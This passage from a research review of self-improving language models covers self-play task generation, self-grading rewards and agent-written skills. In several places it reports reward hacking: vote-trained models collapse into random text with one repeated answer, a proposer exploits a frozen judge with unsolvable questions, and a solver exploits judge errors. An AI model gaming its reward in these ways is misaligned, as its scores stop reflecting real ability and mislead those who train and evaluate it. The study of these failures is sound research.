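With the 5% sample, Qwen3-8B averaged 56.7 across nine benchmarks, compared with 53.7 for R-Zero and 56.0 for a model trained on the full collection. Qwen3-4B averaged 50.7 with R-Few, well below the 54.3 from training on the full collection. R-Few's solver also trains on the labelled examples, which are given extra weight, so better questions from the proposer may explain only part of the gain over R-Zero.

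DiagEvo, described in *Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026), instead uses the solver's past errors. A separate model compares two of the solver's attempts at a question, one that reaches its most common answer and one that doesn't. It looks for the first important difference in their reasoning and adds this to a list of error causes. The proposer aims some questions at causes on the list, favouring those that recur often, and writes others without a target.

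One case began with the equation $\log_2(x-1)+\log_2(x-5)=3$. Both attempts produced two candidate values for $x$, but only one included a check that $x$ was greater than 5. The diagnostic model recorded a failure to check conditions after algebraic steps. Later questions tested for the same failure in other forms, such as $\sqrt{x+6}=x$, where squaring both sides produces the false solution −2. The solver first accepted −2, but in a later attempt it checked −2 in the original equation and rejected it.

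On Qwen3-8B, DiagEvo's mathematics average was 72.3 with a mix of targeted and untargeted questions, 70.1 with targeted questions alone and 69.5 with untargeted questions alone. Targeting the solver's errors therefore helped, but including questions not aimed at those errors also helped.

Published scores vary too much between papers to rank all these systems reliably. For instance, Yu and colleagues list SPICE's average for Qwen3-8B as 55.4, while Wei and colleagues list it as 53.9 on the same nine benchmarks. That 1.5-point gap is as large as many of the claimed improvements, so comparisons within a single experiment are more informative.

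### Does the proposer have to learn?

Several teams tested whether a proposer could work from a good prompt alone, without training. In Absolute Zero, training only the solver lowered the 7B general model's combined average by just 1.4 points. Zhao and colleagues concluded that training the proposer helps but may not be the most important part of the system.

Other systems depended more on training the proposer. For Qwen3-4B, R-Zero's mathematics average was 45.0 with an untrained proposer and about 49 with a trained one. In DiagEvo, keeping the proposer fixed lowered the mathematics average by 3.8 points. In Agent0, a model trained on tasks from an untrained proposer averaged 46.8 in mathematics, below the original model's 49.2.

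Absolute Zero may depend less on a trained proposer because other parts of its design already help keep the tasks varied and correct, which may leave the proposer less to learn. Python supplies the answers, each prompt includes earlier tasks so that the model can avoid copying them, and there are three task types. Removing the earlier tasks from the prompts lowered the mathematics average by about five points, and practising only one task type, deduction, lowered it by more than six. Variety also mattered in R-Zero, where removing the penalty for similar questions lowered performance by 3.3 points.

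### Turning reached states into targets

An agent in a simulated kitchen can practise without a human or a model writing a question. In *STATE2STATE*, Lei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train an agent to reach situations that an explorer has already reached. They tested this method, State2State, mainly in two text-based simulators, ALFWorld for household jobs and ScienceWorld for simple scientific experiments.

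A program first explores by choosing random actions from those the simulator allows. After each action, the simulator returns an observation, a text description of the result. Software discards error messages and other uninformative observations, and limits how often the same one can appear. It then replays the actions three times from the same starting point and keeps an observation as a target only if it appears every time.

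During training, the simulator returns to that starting point, and the agent receives the target observation and has to work out which actions lead to it. The agent earns a reward of 1 if its current observation matches the target, after minor clean-up of the text, and 0 otherwise. The target therefore defines both the task and the reward. The task has at least one known solution because the explorer has already reached the target.

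Qwen3-4B eventually solved 55.5% of ScienceWorld's test tasks with random exploration, compared with 52.6% when a strong language model had explored. Lei and colleagues suggest that the language model visited a narrower range of situations because it tended to pursue the sort of goals people would set. Random exploration also took much less computation.

State2State is a preliminary stage before ordinary reinforcement learning on human-specified tasks. The table shows the percentage of test tasks solved with each stage alone and with both.

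| Model and simulator | No training | State2State only | Human-specified tasks only | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B, ALFWorld | 33.5 | 44.9 | 86.1 | 92.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, ScienceWorld | 23.6 | 21.0 | 49.6 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, ALFWorld | 75.2 | 77.2 | 92.4 | 97.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, ScienceWorld | 31.5 | 33.1 | 52.1 | 56.0 |

On its own, State2State gave mixed results, and the 4B model got slightly worse at ScienceWorld. Lei and colleagues think exact targets may have been too difficult for a small model. Human-specified tasks produced most of the improvement in every case. But doing State2State first added 3.9 to 5.9 points to the final score, including for the model that State2State alone had made worse.

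Some of that advantage could come from the two-stage agents' longer training. On ScienceWorld, the 4B model needed about 50 steps of human-task training after State2State to reach a score that took about 150 steps without it. State2State itself took 80 steps, so the two-stage model trained for only about 20 fewer steps in total.

A further test controlled for the extra practice. One group of agents trained on State2State targets in ScienceWorld, and another trained for the same number of steps on ScienceWorld's human-specified tasks. Both groups then trained on human-specified tasks in ALFWorld. The State2State group solved 89.4% of ALFWorld's test tasks, compared with 86.9% for the other group and 86.1% for agents with no ScienceWorld training. This suggests that reaching varied states taught the agents something more general than completing one simulator's usual tasks, though the evidence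 comes from one small model and two fairly similar environments.

The method needs reproducible states. A text simulator can return to the same starting point, but a live website might change its prices or layout between visits, so requiring an exact match could reject an agent that had taken all the right actions. The observation also has to reveal enough about the underlying state. If it describes a closed cupboard but not its contents, the agent could match the target with the wrong things inside.

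Lei and colleagues also tried State2State on MobileWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a simulated phone, with no human-specified training afterwards. The score rose from 0.275 to 0.308, or about four more successes in a test of only 117 tasks.

### What the designers still chose

These systems replace human task-writers in different ways, and several of them also replace the human answer key.

| System | Where the tasks come from | What determines success |
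|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | The model, prompted with its earlier tasks | Python |
| R-Zero | A copy of the model, prompted to write competition mathematics | The solver's most common answer |
| Agent0 | A copy of the model with a code interpreter | The solver's most common answer |
| SPICE | The model, using web documents | The answer it extracted from the document |
| R-Few | A copy of the model, often with human examples, plus the examples themselves | The solver's most common answer, or a human label |
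| DiagEvo | A copy of the model, partly guided by a list of errors | The solver's most common answer |
| State2State | Random exploration of a simulator | A match with the target observation |

Absolute Zero's designers chose Python, the three task types, the prompts and the list of banned packages. They also excluded programs whose output depends on chance, because these are harder to check. The model could invent any number of puzzles within those limits, but it could not practise anything else.

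The prompt for R-Zero's proposer casts it as "an expert competition-math problem setter", lists branches of mathematics, and asks for problems that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve. People chose the subject and described the intended difficulty, but wrote none of the individual questions.

Agent0's designers chose the code interpreter and gave a bonus to tasks that required it. SPICE's designers selected the document collections, and people had written much of the material in them. R-Few's designers chose the source of the labelled examples and how heavily to weight them. DiagEvo's designers chose the model that diagnoses errors and the rule for when to stop targeting one. They also used 600 labelled questions to tune the system and decide which version of the solver to keep, though the solver didn't train on them.

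The choice of base model also affects which tasks a proposer generates. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) had several models generate 1,000 requests each without any examples. The models produced noticeably different mixtures of requests, which the researchers attribute to pretraining. They also estimated how many distinct kinds of request each set contained. The highest estimate without examples was 12.0, from DeepSeek-V4. Drawing on a full pool of 175 example instructions raised the estimate to 29.1. A proposer that starts without examples is therefore still biased towards certain tasks by whatever its developers used for pretraining.

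State2State has the least human input into individual tasks, since its targets come from random actions. But its designers chose the simulators, the filters and the rule for matching observations. In ScienceWorld, they also made the explorer favour movement at first and, later, actions that change things. Any informative observation that the explorer could reproduce was eligible as a target, whether or not a person would want it. The agent then trained on human-specified tasks, from which it learned which outcomes people ask for.

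## Can a model grade its own answers?

Absolute Zero could use Python to check answers because all its tasks were about programs. R-Zero, Agent0 and DiagEvo had no such check, so they treated the solver's most common answer as correct. Other systems reward a model for being confident, or use a model as the judge and sometimes train that judge alongside the solver. All of these systems remove the human answer key, but most still start from questions, base models or judges that people helped to make.

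### Rewarding the most common answer

TTRL, a method from 2025, uses the same vote as R-Zero on existing questions that have no answer key. Every attempt that gives the most common answer earns a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0.

Suppose a model attempts a problem 100 times, gets it right 40 times, and is then trained to favor its most common answer. If no wrong answer appears more than five times, the correct answer is the most common and training reinforces it. But if 45 of the 60 errors come from the same slip, such as forgetting to halve a quantity, that wrong answer outnumbers the correct one 45 to 40. Training then reinforces the slip and makes the correct answer less likely, even though the model started out just as accurate as in the first case.

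He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out how quickly this can compound. If a share $p$ of attempts give the winning answer, fully optimising for that vote changes the share to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p},$$

where $\beta$ again sets how tightly training holds the model to its starting point. With $\beta = 1$, the shared error grows from 45% of attempts to 69% after one round and 86% after two. The correct answer shrinks from 40% to 23% and then 10%. A real training step covers only part of this distance, but in the same direction. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* reaches the same conclusion in a separate proof: *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) shows that a vote reward drives the model's likeliest answer towards certainty, whether or not it is true.

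The vote can still work well for a while. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three collections of mathematics problems, with 32 attempts per problem and no answer key. In all three cases, accuracy on other problems peaked at about double the base model's. On two of the collections, training on the vote worked about as well as training on the correct answers.

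The third collection, DAPO, has 17,398 harder problems. Training on the vote reached about 75% of the final performance achieved by training on correct answers, and then accuracy fell sharply. The collapsed model wrote almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every question. This earns a perfect reward because the attempts always agree.

### Rewarding confidence

Intuitor, another 2025 method, doesn't compare answers at all. As a language model writes, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Intuitor's reward is the average distance between those probabilities and a uniform distribution $U$, in which every token is equally likely:

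$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \mathrm{KL}\big(U \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big).$$

Here $x$ is the question and $y$ is the model's response. The reward, called self-certainty, is high when the model gives some tokens much higher probability than others, whether or not the answer is right.

He and colleagues compared self-certainty, the vote and three other confidence rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Accuracy rose and then fell with all five. Rewarding the probability of the whole response made responses too short, because each extra token multiplies that probability by a number below one. If each token has a probability of 90%, a 10-token response has a probability of 35%, and a 100-token response has one of about 0.003%. Two rewards for low entropy (low uncertainty about the next token) led to repetitive text, which is easy to predict. Performance deteriorated most slowly with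 self-certainty and the vote.

To see what such training changes, He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using one of the entropy rewards. The model's default answer switched between right and wrong in only three cases. In the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it already gave.

### How long self-rewarded training lasts

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested the vote and self-certainty on several models and subjects. Self-certainty collapsed in every setting. The vote produced lasting gains only for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model with extra pretraining in mathematics. The table shows when other models failed under the vote.

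| Study | Model | Training questions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafayat and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics | Peaked at 400–600 steps, then fell |
| Rahman and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | Science | Improved at first, collapsed after 500 steps |
| He and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Mathematics | Rewards almost entirely wrong by step 200 |
| He and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | Failed by step 40 |

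Better settings delay the collapse but don't seem to prevent it. He and colleagues tuned four settings for each of their five rewards, and the model eventually got worse under nearly every combination. Combining the most stable choices postponed the collapse to about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the questions.

The number of questions matters more. With 32 or 128 questions, training by vote stayed stable for all 600 steps, while sets of 512 or more consistently led to reward hacking. Voting is therefore more useful for adapting a model to a small set of questions. Training on the 40 unlabelled problems of AMC 2023, a mathematics competition, improved accuracy without a collapse.

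It seems odd that more practice material should be worse. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, explains it with a simplified model of $N$ questions that each have two possible answers. Let $z_i$ be the model's leaning on question $i$. Part of this leaning is specific to the question, and part comes from a bias shared by all questions, such as a preference for a particular number. On average, the leaning changes at the rate

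$$\dot z_i = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $F$ is the push from the vote, $\langle F\rangle$ is its average over all questions, and $\lambda$ measures how strongly the shared bias affects each answer.

The first term pushes the model toward the majority answer to each question. It weakens as the number of questions $N$ grows, because each question gets a smaller share of the training, but the second term does not, because every question contributes to the shared bias. If different questions favour different answers, their contributions nearly cancel at first, but a small chance imbalance can grow while the model is still unsure. With few questions, the model settles on its answers before this happens, but with many it stays unsure long enough for the shared bias to outweigh the first term, and it ends up giving every question the same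 answer.

In a small Transformer, the type of neural network used in LLMs, removing the shared direction prevented the collapse and restoring that direction brought it back, which is good evidence for the mechanism. The theory is less useful for forecasting, because Ding found that predictions from the network's initial state underestimated how often it would collapse.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. First, they used accuracy on a labelled 1% of the data to decide when to stop training, but this requires a small answer key. Second, they computed the votes once, from the original model, and kept those labels fixed. This was stable and performed about as well, though the labels could never improve. Third, they trained on only the easiest third of the problems, using how strongly the attempts agreed to identify them without an answer key. This delayed the collapse considerably.

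Later methods compare answers across related questions, or intervene when correct answers start to disappear from the vote. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, the reward still depends on the model's own distribution of answers even with these safeguards.

### Why an improvement may not come from the grades

A model's improvement after grading itself may not mean that its grades were informative. According to Rahman and colleagues, Shao and colleagues found in 2025 that random or incorrect rewards sometimes worked as well as rewards based on the true answers, a result known as "spurious rewards." Techniques that helped one family of models often failed on another.

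He and colleagues ran a similar test with the vote, using 32 problems on which the base model usually gave the same wrong answer. After 100 training steps, none of the winning answers were correct, but the model's scores on two other sets of competition problems had risen. Rahman and colleagues instead replaced some correct labels with the model's most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels corrupted, while Llama models got worse once half were wrong.

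The most plausible explanation is that this training brings out abilities the base model already has. For example, He and colleagues cite an account in which early gains come from learning the correct output format. A model could learn that format even if the reward often favours wrong answers.

Claims about self-grading therefore need a comparison with the same training under random rewards and tests on more than one model family. This applies to much of the self-play research, which relies heavily on Qwen models. Without such a comparison, a higher score may still be a real improvement, but it doesn't show that the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

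Rahman and colleagues also got the vote to work on Llama-3.2-3B, where it had previously failed, by first fine-tuning the model on 43,500 mathematics problems with the reasoning written out. Further pretraining on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text made the gains much larger. Fine-tuning on the same problems with only the final solutions did not help. This model could therefore learn through reinforcement learning without an answer key only after training on a large number of demonstrations.

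### The gap between checking and answering

Self-grading can add information if a model is better at checking answers than at producing them. Song and colleagues call this advantage the generation-verification gap in *Mind the Gap* (2024). A simple way to measure it is to have a model check its own answers, then compare the accuracy of those it accepts with the accuracy of all its answers.

Suppose a fraction $a$ of the answers are right, and the check accepts a fraction $t$ of the right answers and $f$ of the wrong ones. The gap is then

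$$\frac{a\,t}{a\,t + (1-a)f} - a.$$

If 40 of 100 answers are right, and the check accepts 32 of those and 12 of the 60 wrong ones, then 32 of the 44 accepted answers are right. That is 73%, compared with 40% before the check, so the gap is 33 points. A check that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate has a gap of zero, however strict it is. If it accepts wrong answers at a higher rate, the gap is negative and selecting answers this way lowers the share that are right. The vote in the earlier example had a negative gap when 45 attempts shared the same error, because all the accepted answers were wrong.

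The gap can be small or absent even in elementary mathematics. *Mind the Gap* reports relative gaps, which are rescaled, of about −6% to 9% for seven sizes of the older Qwen-1.5 model on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The smallest model had no positive gap with any checking method. The 14-billion-parameter model had a gap of −6.1% with a multiple-choice check but +1.8% when it reasoned in writing before giving a yes-or-no verdict. A model's ability to grade itself therefore depends on how it checks its answers as well as on its size.

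Countdown puzzles are much better suited to self-grading. The solver combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 46 from 3, 7 and 25. Finding $3 \times 7 + 25$ may take some searching, but checking it takes one line of arithmetic. When He and colleagues had Qwen3 models judge their own Countdown solutions, accuracy rose more than with an entropy reward. The judge's verdicts became less reliable around step 200 as the solver exploited its mistakes, but they then recovered, and true performance kept rising. An instruction-tuned model with 1.7 billion parameters improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. Self-judging worked for the base version with only one of two checking prompts, so the gap between solving and checking also depends on whether the model can follow checking instructions.

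### Training the judge as well

A fixed judge that works well at first may fail once the questions get harder. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment*, tested this with an agent that answers questions by searching a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct acted as proposer, solver and judge, with all three roles sharing the same weights. The solver earned a reward when the judge accepted its answer. The proposer earned the entropy of the judge's verdicts on several attempts,

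$$-p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the share of attempts that the judge accepted. Like R-Zero's proposer reward, this is highest at one half.

When the researchers stopped training the judge, the system improved for two cycles and then stalled in the third. The proposer had started writing extremely hard or unsolvable questions, for which the judge's verdicts were effectively random. Random verdicts split about evenly, so the proposer got as much reward for an unsolvable question as for a well-chosen one, even though the solver learned nothing from the unsolvable one.

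Training the judge on questions and attempts from the loop largely fixed this, and the agent eventually outperformed Search-R1, a system trained on existing questions and answers. Progress still levelled off after several cycles. Sun and colleagues then gave the judge real data equal to 1% of Search-R1's training set, and the solver improved further. The judge appears to have limited the solver's progress, and a few outside labels helped more than additional self-generated ones.

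G-Zero removes the judge. In Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, a proposer writes an open-ended request and a hint for answering it. A second model, which plays the role of solver, responds once without the hint and once with it. The proposer's reward measures how much less likely the unaided response $a$ becomes when the model sees the hint $h$:

$$\delta = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[\log\pi(a_t \mid q, a_{<t}) - \log\pi(a_t \mid q, h, a_{<t})\big],$$

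where $q$ is the request and $T$ is the response's length in tokens. A large $\delta$ should mean that the request was difficult and the hint useful. The solver then trains to prefer its hinted responses to its unaided ones. The researchers use only the pairs in the lower half of $\delta$ values, partly because a hint with a very large effect may simply give away the answer.

This formula does not test whether the hint is correct, so a misleading hint could also produce a large $\delta$. After two rounds, the average benchmark score rose modestly, from 33.95 to 35.43 for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.77 to 43.90 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

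J-Zero, from August 2026, keeps a judge and trains it too. Training a judge on its own verdicts would risk reinforcing its mistakes, so Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, decide which of two responses should be better from how the system produced them. In one type of pair, the solver's response counts as better than the proposer's, since only the solver has trained to answer. In the other, the proposer splits a task into three to five parts, the solver answers each, and the proposer combines the results. This combined response counts as better than the solver's single attempt. With $J$ for the judge's score, $\sigma$ for a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and $y^+$ and $y^-$ for the supposedly better and worse responses, the judge trains to minimise

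$$-\log\sigma\big(J(x,y^+) - J(x,y^-)\big).$$

The table gives average scores for Qwen3-4B-Base on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks.

| Method | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| No training | 44.91 | 9.58 |
| R-Zero | 49.64 | 12.66 |
| G-Zero | 47.41 | 10.89 |
| J-Zero, frozen judge | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| J-Zero | 54.38 | 20.81 |

R-Zero and G-Zero peaked after two iterations. J-Zero with a frozen judge levelled off after about three, while the full system, which also trains the judge, was still improving at the tenth. Training the judge helped, especially on open-ended tasks, but the version with a frozen judge still achieved about 80% of the full system's gain on checkable tasks and 60% on open-ended ones. That judge was an existing reward model, trained on preference data that people and AI systems had curated together. J-Zero therefore starts with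 a good deal of human judgement, even though it uses no human-written questions or answers. J-Zero also used benchmark scores to decide when to stop training.

Chu and colleagues attribute the frozen judge's plateau to its limited ability, but their test of a smaller judge complicates this explanation. A frozen judge with 3 billion parameters led to a higher open-ended score than the 8-billion-parameter one (19.58 against 16.37), though a slightly lower score on checkable tasks.

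The assumption about which response is better was also unreliable at first. Claude Opus 4.8, used as an outside evaluator, preferred the combined response to the single attempt in only 21% of comparisons in the first iteration, and in fewer than half until the fourth. That share later rose to 70–80%. Since these pairs made up half of the data used to train the judge, many of the early labels were probably wrong. The solver's response beat the proposer's more consistently, in 88% of comparisons at first and about 66% later.

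J-Zero's ten iterations also gave the solver only 150 training steps, 15 per iteration, whereas the vote often took several hundred steps to collapse. The steps aren't the same size, so the comparison is rough, but J-Zero has not yet had a comparably long test. Its gains were also much smaller on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, where the combined average rose from 30.55 to 31.67, perhaps because the model's earlier instruction tuning had left less room for improvement.

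A judge described as "evolving" doesn't necessarily learn. *Hybrid Open-Ended Tri-Evolution Makes Better Deep Researcher* (Piao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed model to judge an agent that writes research reports. The model keeps revising its grading rubrics and can add a criterion when it detects a new strength or a new form of reward hacking, but its ability to apply the criteria stays the same. After the first step, half of the agent's practice tasks come from an existing training set.

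## Can agents write useful skills from their own experience?

Self-grading systems such as J-Zero change a model's weights, whereas Voyager improved by saving programs that its judge had accepted. Today a skill is usually a folder containing a page of instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference files. The agent sees the skill's name and a short description, and opens the folder if the skill looks useful.

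A good skill can greatly improve an agent's performance. In one task from *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), agents had to find flood-risk stations from river measurements. Without a skill, they improvised statistics and passed 1.9% of the time. With a human-curated skill that named the US Geological Survey's standard method and the functions that calculate it, they passed 68.5% of the time. If agents could write such skills themselves, they would need fewer people to show them how to do a job.

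### Skills written before any practice

SkillsBench now has 87 tasks, in fields from cybersecurity to finance. Each has a human-written instruction, a reference solution and a program that checks the agent's output. Agents attempt the tasks with no skills, with human-curated skills or, in some cases, with skills they wrote themselves.

In the first version, from February 2026, curated skills raised the pass rate by about 16.2 points on average, while self-generated skills lowered it by 1.3. Jiang and colleagues took this as a sign that models can't yet reliably write procedures that help them. The gap was wider in a later version. The table shows the later version's pass rates, in percent, for three agents.

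| Agent | No skills | Self-generated | Human-curated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

Curated skills raised scores by 18.2 to 24.8 points, while skills the agents wrote themselves lowered them by 8.1 to 11.5. The two versions used different sets of agents and tasks, so the larger loss doesn't mean newer models write worse skills.

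The later version splits the self-generated condition into two sessions. In the first, a "creator" agent receives the task and Anthropic's skill-creator, a skill for writing skills. Its prompt includes the instruction "Do not solve the task directly." In the second, a fresh "solver" agent attempts the task with only the creator's skills available. The creator can look at the task's files, but it never finds out whether its skill works and cannot revise it afterwards. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can write down a good procedure in advance, rather than whether it can learn through practice.

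Li and colleagues examined individual runs and found that in ten of twelve runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the solver never opened or mentioned the generated skills. An unopened skill can't easily explain a lower score, so part of the deficit for these two agents remains unexplained. In Claude Code, the two sessions shared a working environment, and writing the skill sometimes used up effort needed for the task. In one case the creator produced a correct file but saved it in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task.

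Some skills that solvers did use stated mistakes as fact. One said that the coordinates in a 3D scan were in millimetres and included a script to convert them. Both solvers ran the script without question and submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand. The human-curated skill warned against this assumption. However, the benchmark's maintainers later changed the verifier to accept the millimetre reading as well, which makes the case less clear. The clearest success for a self-generated skill was a case of leakage, because the skill listed the exact faulty components of the app that the solver had to repair.

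The curated skills also had an advantage, because reviewers ran agents with and without each task's curated skill and rejected tasks where it made no measurable difference. The gain of 18 to 25 points is therefore probably larger than an ordinary human-written skill would provide. The human skills had also passed a practical test that the agents' skills had not. Even so, across a larger group of 18 agent configurations, curated skills lowered the average pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, for instance by prescribing a complicated procedure where a simple one would have worked.

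### Letting other agents try the skill

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillEvolver*, let the authoring agent practise. They used 83 SkillsBench tasks, each with a training variant for practice and a separate variant for the final test. Four fresh agents attempt the training variant, each following a different plan. The authoring agent compares the successful and failed attempts and writes what made the difference into a skill. A separate auditor checks the skill for answers copied from the training variant and for claims that the attempts don't support. In the second round, four more agents attempt the task with the skill installed, which can reveal a misleading instruction or a script that the agents don't run.

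With Opus 4.6, the pass rate was 29.9% without skills and 43.6% with human-curated ones. SkillEvolver reached 48.2% after one round and 56.9% after two. Zhang and colleagues also adapted Anthropic's skill-creator so that other agents did the work it normally leaves to humans, including designing tests and grading results. This adapted version had access to the same training variant as SkillEvolver but reached only 33.9%.

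The same model wrote the skills in both systems, so this is a fairly direct test of how much the method of revision matters. But the comparison favors SkillEvolver, because Zhang and colleagues didn't run it on 20 tasks that the agent could already solve, where it might have lowered the pass rate. On the tasks of this kind where they ran skill-creator, the pass rate was 45%, compared with 94% without a skill. Leaving these tasks out for SkillEvolver could account for about ten of the 23 points between the two systems. SkillEvolver still did much better where the agent most needed a skill. On 11 tasks that the agent had never solved without a skill but often solved with a human-curated one, SkillEvolver's pass rate was 78% and skill-creator's was 11%.

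SkillEvolver beat the human-curated skills on 24 tasks, lost on 21 and tied on 38, so its higher average comes more from large gains on some tasks than from consistently better results.

### How Skill∞ revises a skill

In *Skill∞*, Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the same 83 tasks but gave the authoring agent more control over the search. The agent starts from a template with no task-specific advice and can create up to four revised versions. One task that illustrates the steps is exporting the parts of a 3D scene as separate and combined files.

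1. The agent reads the record of a practice attempt to diagnose what went wrong. Here all 60 individual parts were correct, but a combined file failed the geometry check. The exporter had left out nested parts and ignored their positions in the overall scene.
2. It writes one or two candidate skills, each with a proposal that gives the evidence, the change, the expected effect and a result that would prove the idea wrong. For the 3D scene, it added an export script and rules for handling nested parts.
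3. Another agent attempts the task with the candidate installed, and the verifier scores the result.
4. An independent reviewer, which has not seen the author's reasoning, checks the candidate. It rejects skills that make no real change, that agents never load or that are unusable as written.

The authoring agent then chooses which version to develop further, or stops. In this example, the starting template failed all five test runs and the final skill passed all five.

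The table gives the results with GPT-6 Luna, all in the Codex harness.

| Source of the skills | Pass rate (%) |
|---|---:|
| Self-generated before the attempt | 42.9 |
| No skills | 45.5 |
| Anthropic's skill-creator, adapted | 48.0 |
| SkillEvolver | 54.5 |
| Skill∞ with its original procedure | 55.9 |
| Human-curated | 56.4 |
| Skill∞ with its revised procedure | 60.7 |

The agent produced the "revised procedure" by using the same loop to improve its own instructions for optimising skills, much as other agents rewrite their own code. With the original instructions, Skill∞ almost matched the human-curated skills, so most of its improvement over having no skills came from practising and revising its skills.

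Tao and colleagues let the agent rewrite how it diagnosed failures, reviewed candidates and chose between them, but didn't let it change the verifiers or the scoring formula. The agent therefore couldn't make a revised procedure look better by marking its own work more generously. The separate test variants gave some protection against skills that were just memorised solutions to the practice tasks.

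Skill∞ beat human-curated skills by 4.3 points, and it was also ahead with another model and in another harness. But much of the 4.3-point lead came from five mathematics tasks, on which Skill∞ scored 92% and the human-curated skills 40%. Without those tasks, the lead would shrink to about 1.3 points. The human-curated skills did better in cybersecurity (68.6% against 51.4%), natural science (67.1% against 57.1%) and finance (37.8% against 26.7%).

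A larger search budget seems to help. On a subset of tasks, the pass rate was 12.5% without a skill, 47.5% with one candidate and 82.5% with eight. But Tao and colleagues chose tasks on which the usual budget of four candidates had already worked well, so the average task would probably benefit less.

In Skill∞, the agent writes the skill itself but still relies on a lot of other human help. People supplied the original tasks and their verifiers. The agent's instructions also let it read the tests and reference solutions for its practice tasks, so it can learn from worked examples as well as from its own mistakes.

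### Practising without an answer key

Outside a benchmark, an agent may have no verifier or reference solution to practise with. In *OpenSkill*, Yan, Song and colleagues (2026) tried to replace both with public documents. Given only a task's instructions and environment, their system searches documentation, code repositories, papers and websites. It uses some of this material to write the skill and some to write practice tests, which it does in a separate session. A test might check the number of rows in a well-known dataset or the output format given in a library's documentation. The agent then revises the skill for up to three rounds, and looks up more information if the failures suggest that it lacks knowledge. The system filters out searches for the benchmark's name and never sees the real tests or answers while building the skill.

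On SkillsBench, OpenSkill performed almost as well as human-curated skills without using any answers to the target tasks. With Opus 4.6 it reached 43.6%, compared with 25.5% without skills and 44.5% with human-curated ones. With GPT 5.2 it reached 42.1%, compared with 25.0% and 44.8%.

However, the practice tests only weakly predicted the real result, agreeing with it in 60.7% of 84 cases. When the practice tests passed, the real tests also passed 56.9% of the time, compared with 48.8% overall. A failure was more informative, since only 31% of the cases that failed the practice tests passed the real ones. Yan and colleagues also had Opus 4.6 compare the two sets of tests on 15 tasks. In that comparison, the practice tests addressed 88.9% of the real tests' purposes. This high coverage is compatible with the modest agreement because an agent must pass all the real tests, so missing a single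 requirement can make an otherwise good attempt fail.

Too many rounds of revision against imperfect tests can also make a skill worse. On SocialMaze, a benchmark of social reasoning, OpenSkill scored highest, at 82.7%, with a limit of three rounds. Its score fell to 79.9% with a limit of five and 78.0% with a limit of ten, both below the 81.6% that the same model, Opus 4.6, scored without any skill.

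Yan and colleagues tested the documents and the practice tests separately on the same benchmark. Skills written with neither scored 74.5%. Adding documents raised the score to 80.6%, adding practice tests to 80.8%, and adding both to 82.7%. Outside knowledge and feedback were about equally useful here. But most of their benefit came from undoing the harm of a poor skill, since the full system scored only 1.1 points higher than using no skill.

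Du, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Agent Design*, told their agent even less. It played the card game Slay the Spire and the strategy game Civilization V by looking at the screen and using the mouse. The prompts did not include goals, rules or even the games' names, though GPT-4o, the model behind the agent, may have recognised the games.

A skill in this system is a fixed sequence of clicks and drags. The agent starts with an empty library and builds longer sequences by adding random actions to ones that already work. It keeps a new sequence only if the screen visibly changes. GPT-4o judges how well a skill worked by comparing screenshots from before and after it runs. Screen changes and visible progress in the game therefore replace an explicit reward. The agent revises or deletes skills that repeatedly do badly.

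The agent cleared 13 floors in Slay the Spire, and in Civilization V it played 50 turns and researched eight technologies. GPT-4o on its own, with equally little information, cleared one floor and researched nothing. Even when Du and colleagues told it about the games' aims and controls, it cleared only eight floors and researched one technology.

The growing library's contribution is less clear. Over four rounds of 100 actions each in Slay the Spire, the agent started the first round with no skills and the last with 96, but the number of floors it cleared rose only from six to eight. Choosing well among the skills apparently mattered more than the screen-change filter. Removing the filter reduced progress from six floors to five, while removing the search procedure that chose between skills reduced it to one.

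A changed screen is also an ambiguous reward, because opening a useless menu changes many pixels while preparing a defence may change very few. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their system can miss actions with subtle or delayed effects. The system's skills replay recorded actions, so they don't carry over from one game to the other. The games' designers also supplied a good deal of structure by building in floors, turns and technologies that make progress visible.

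### Do other benchmarks show the same pattern?

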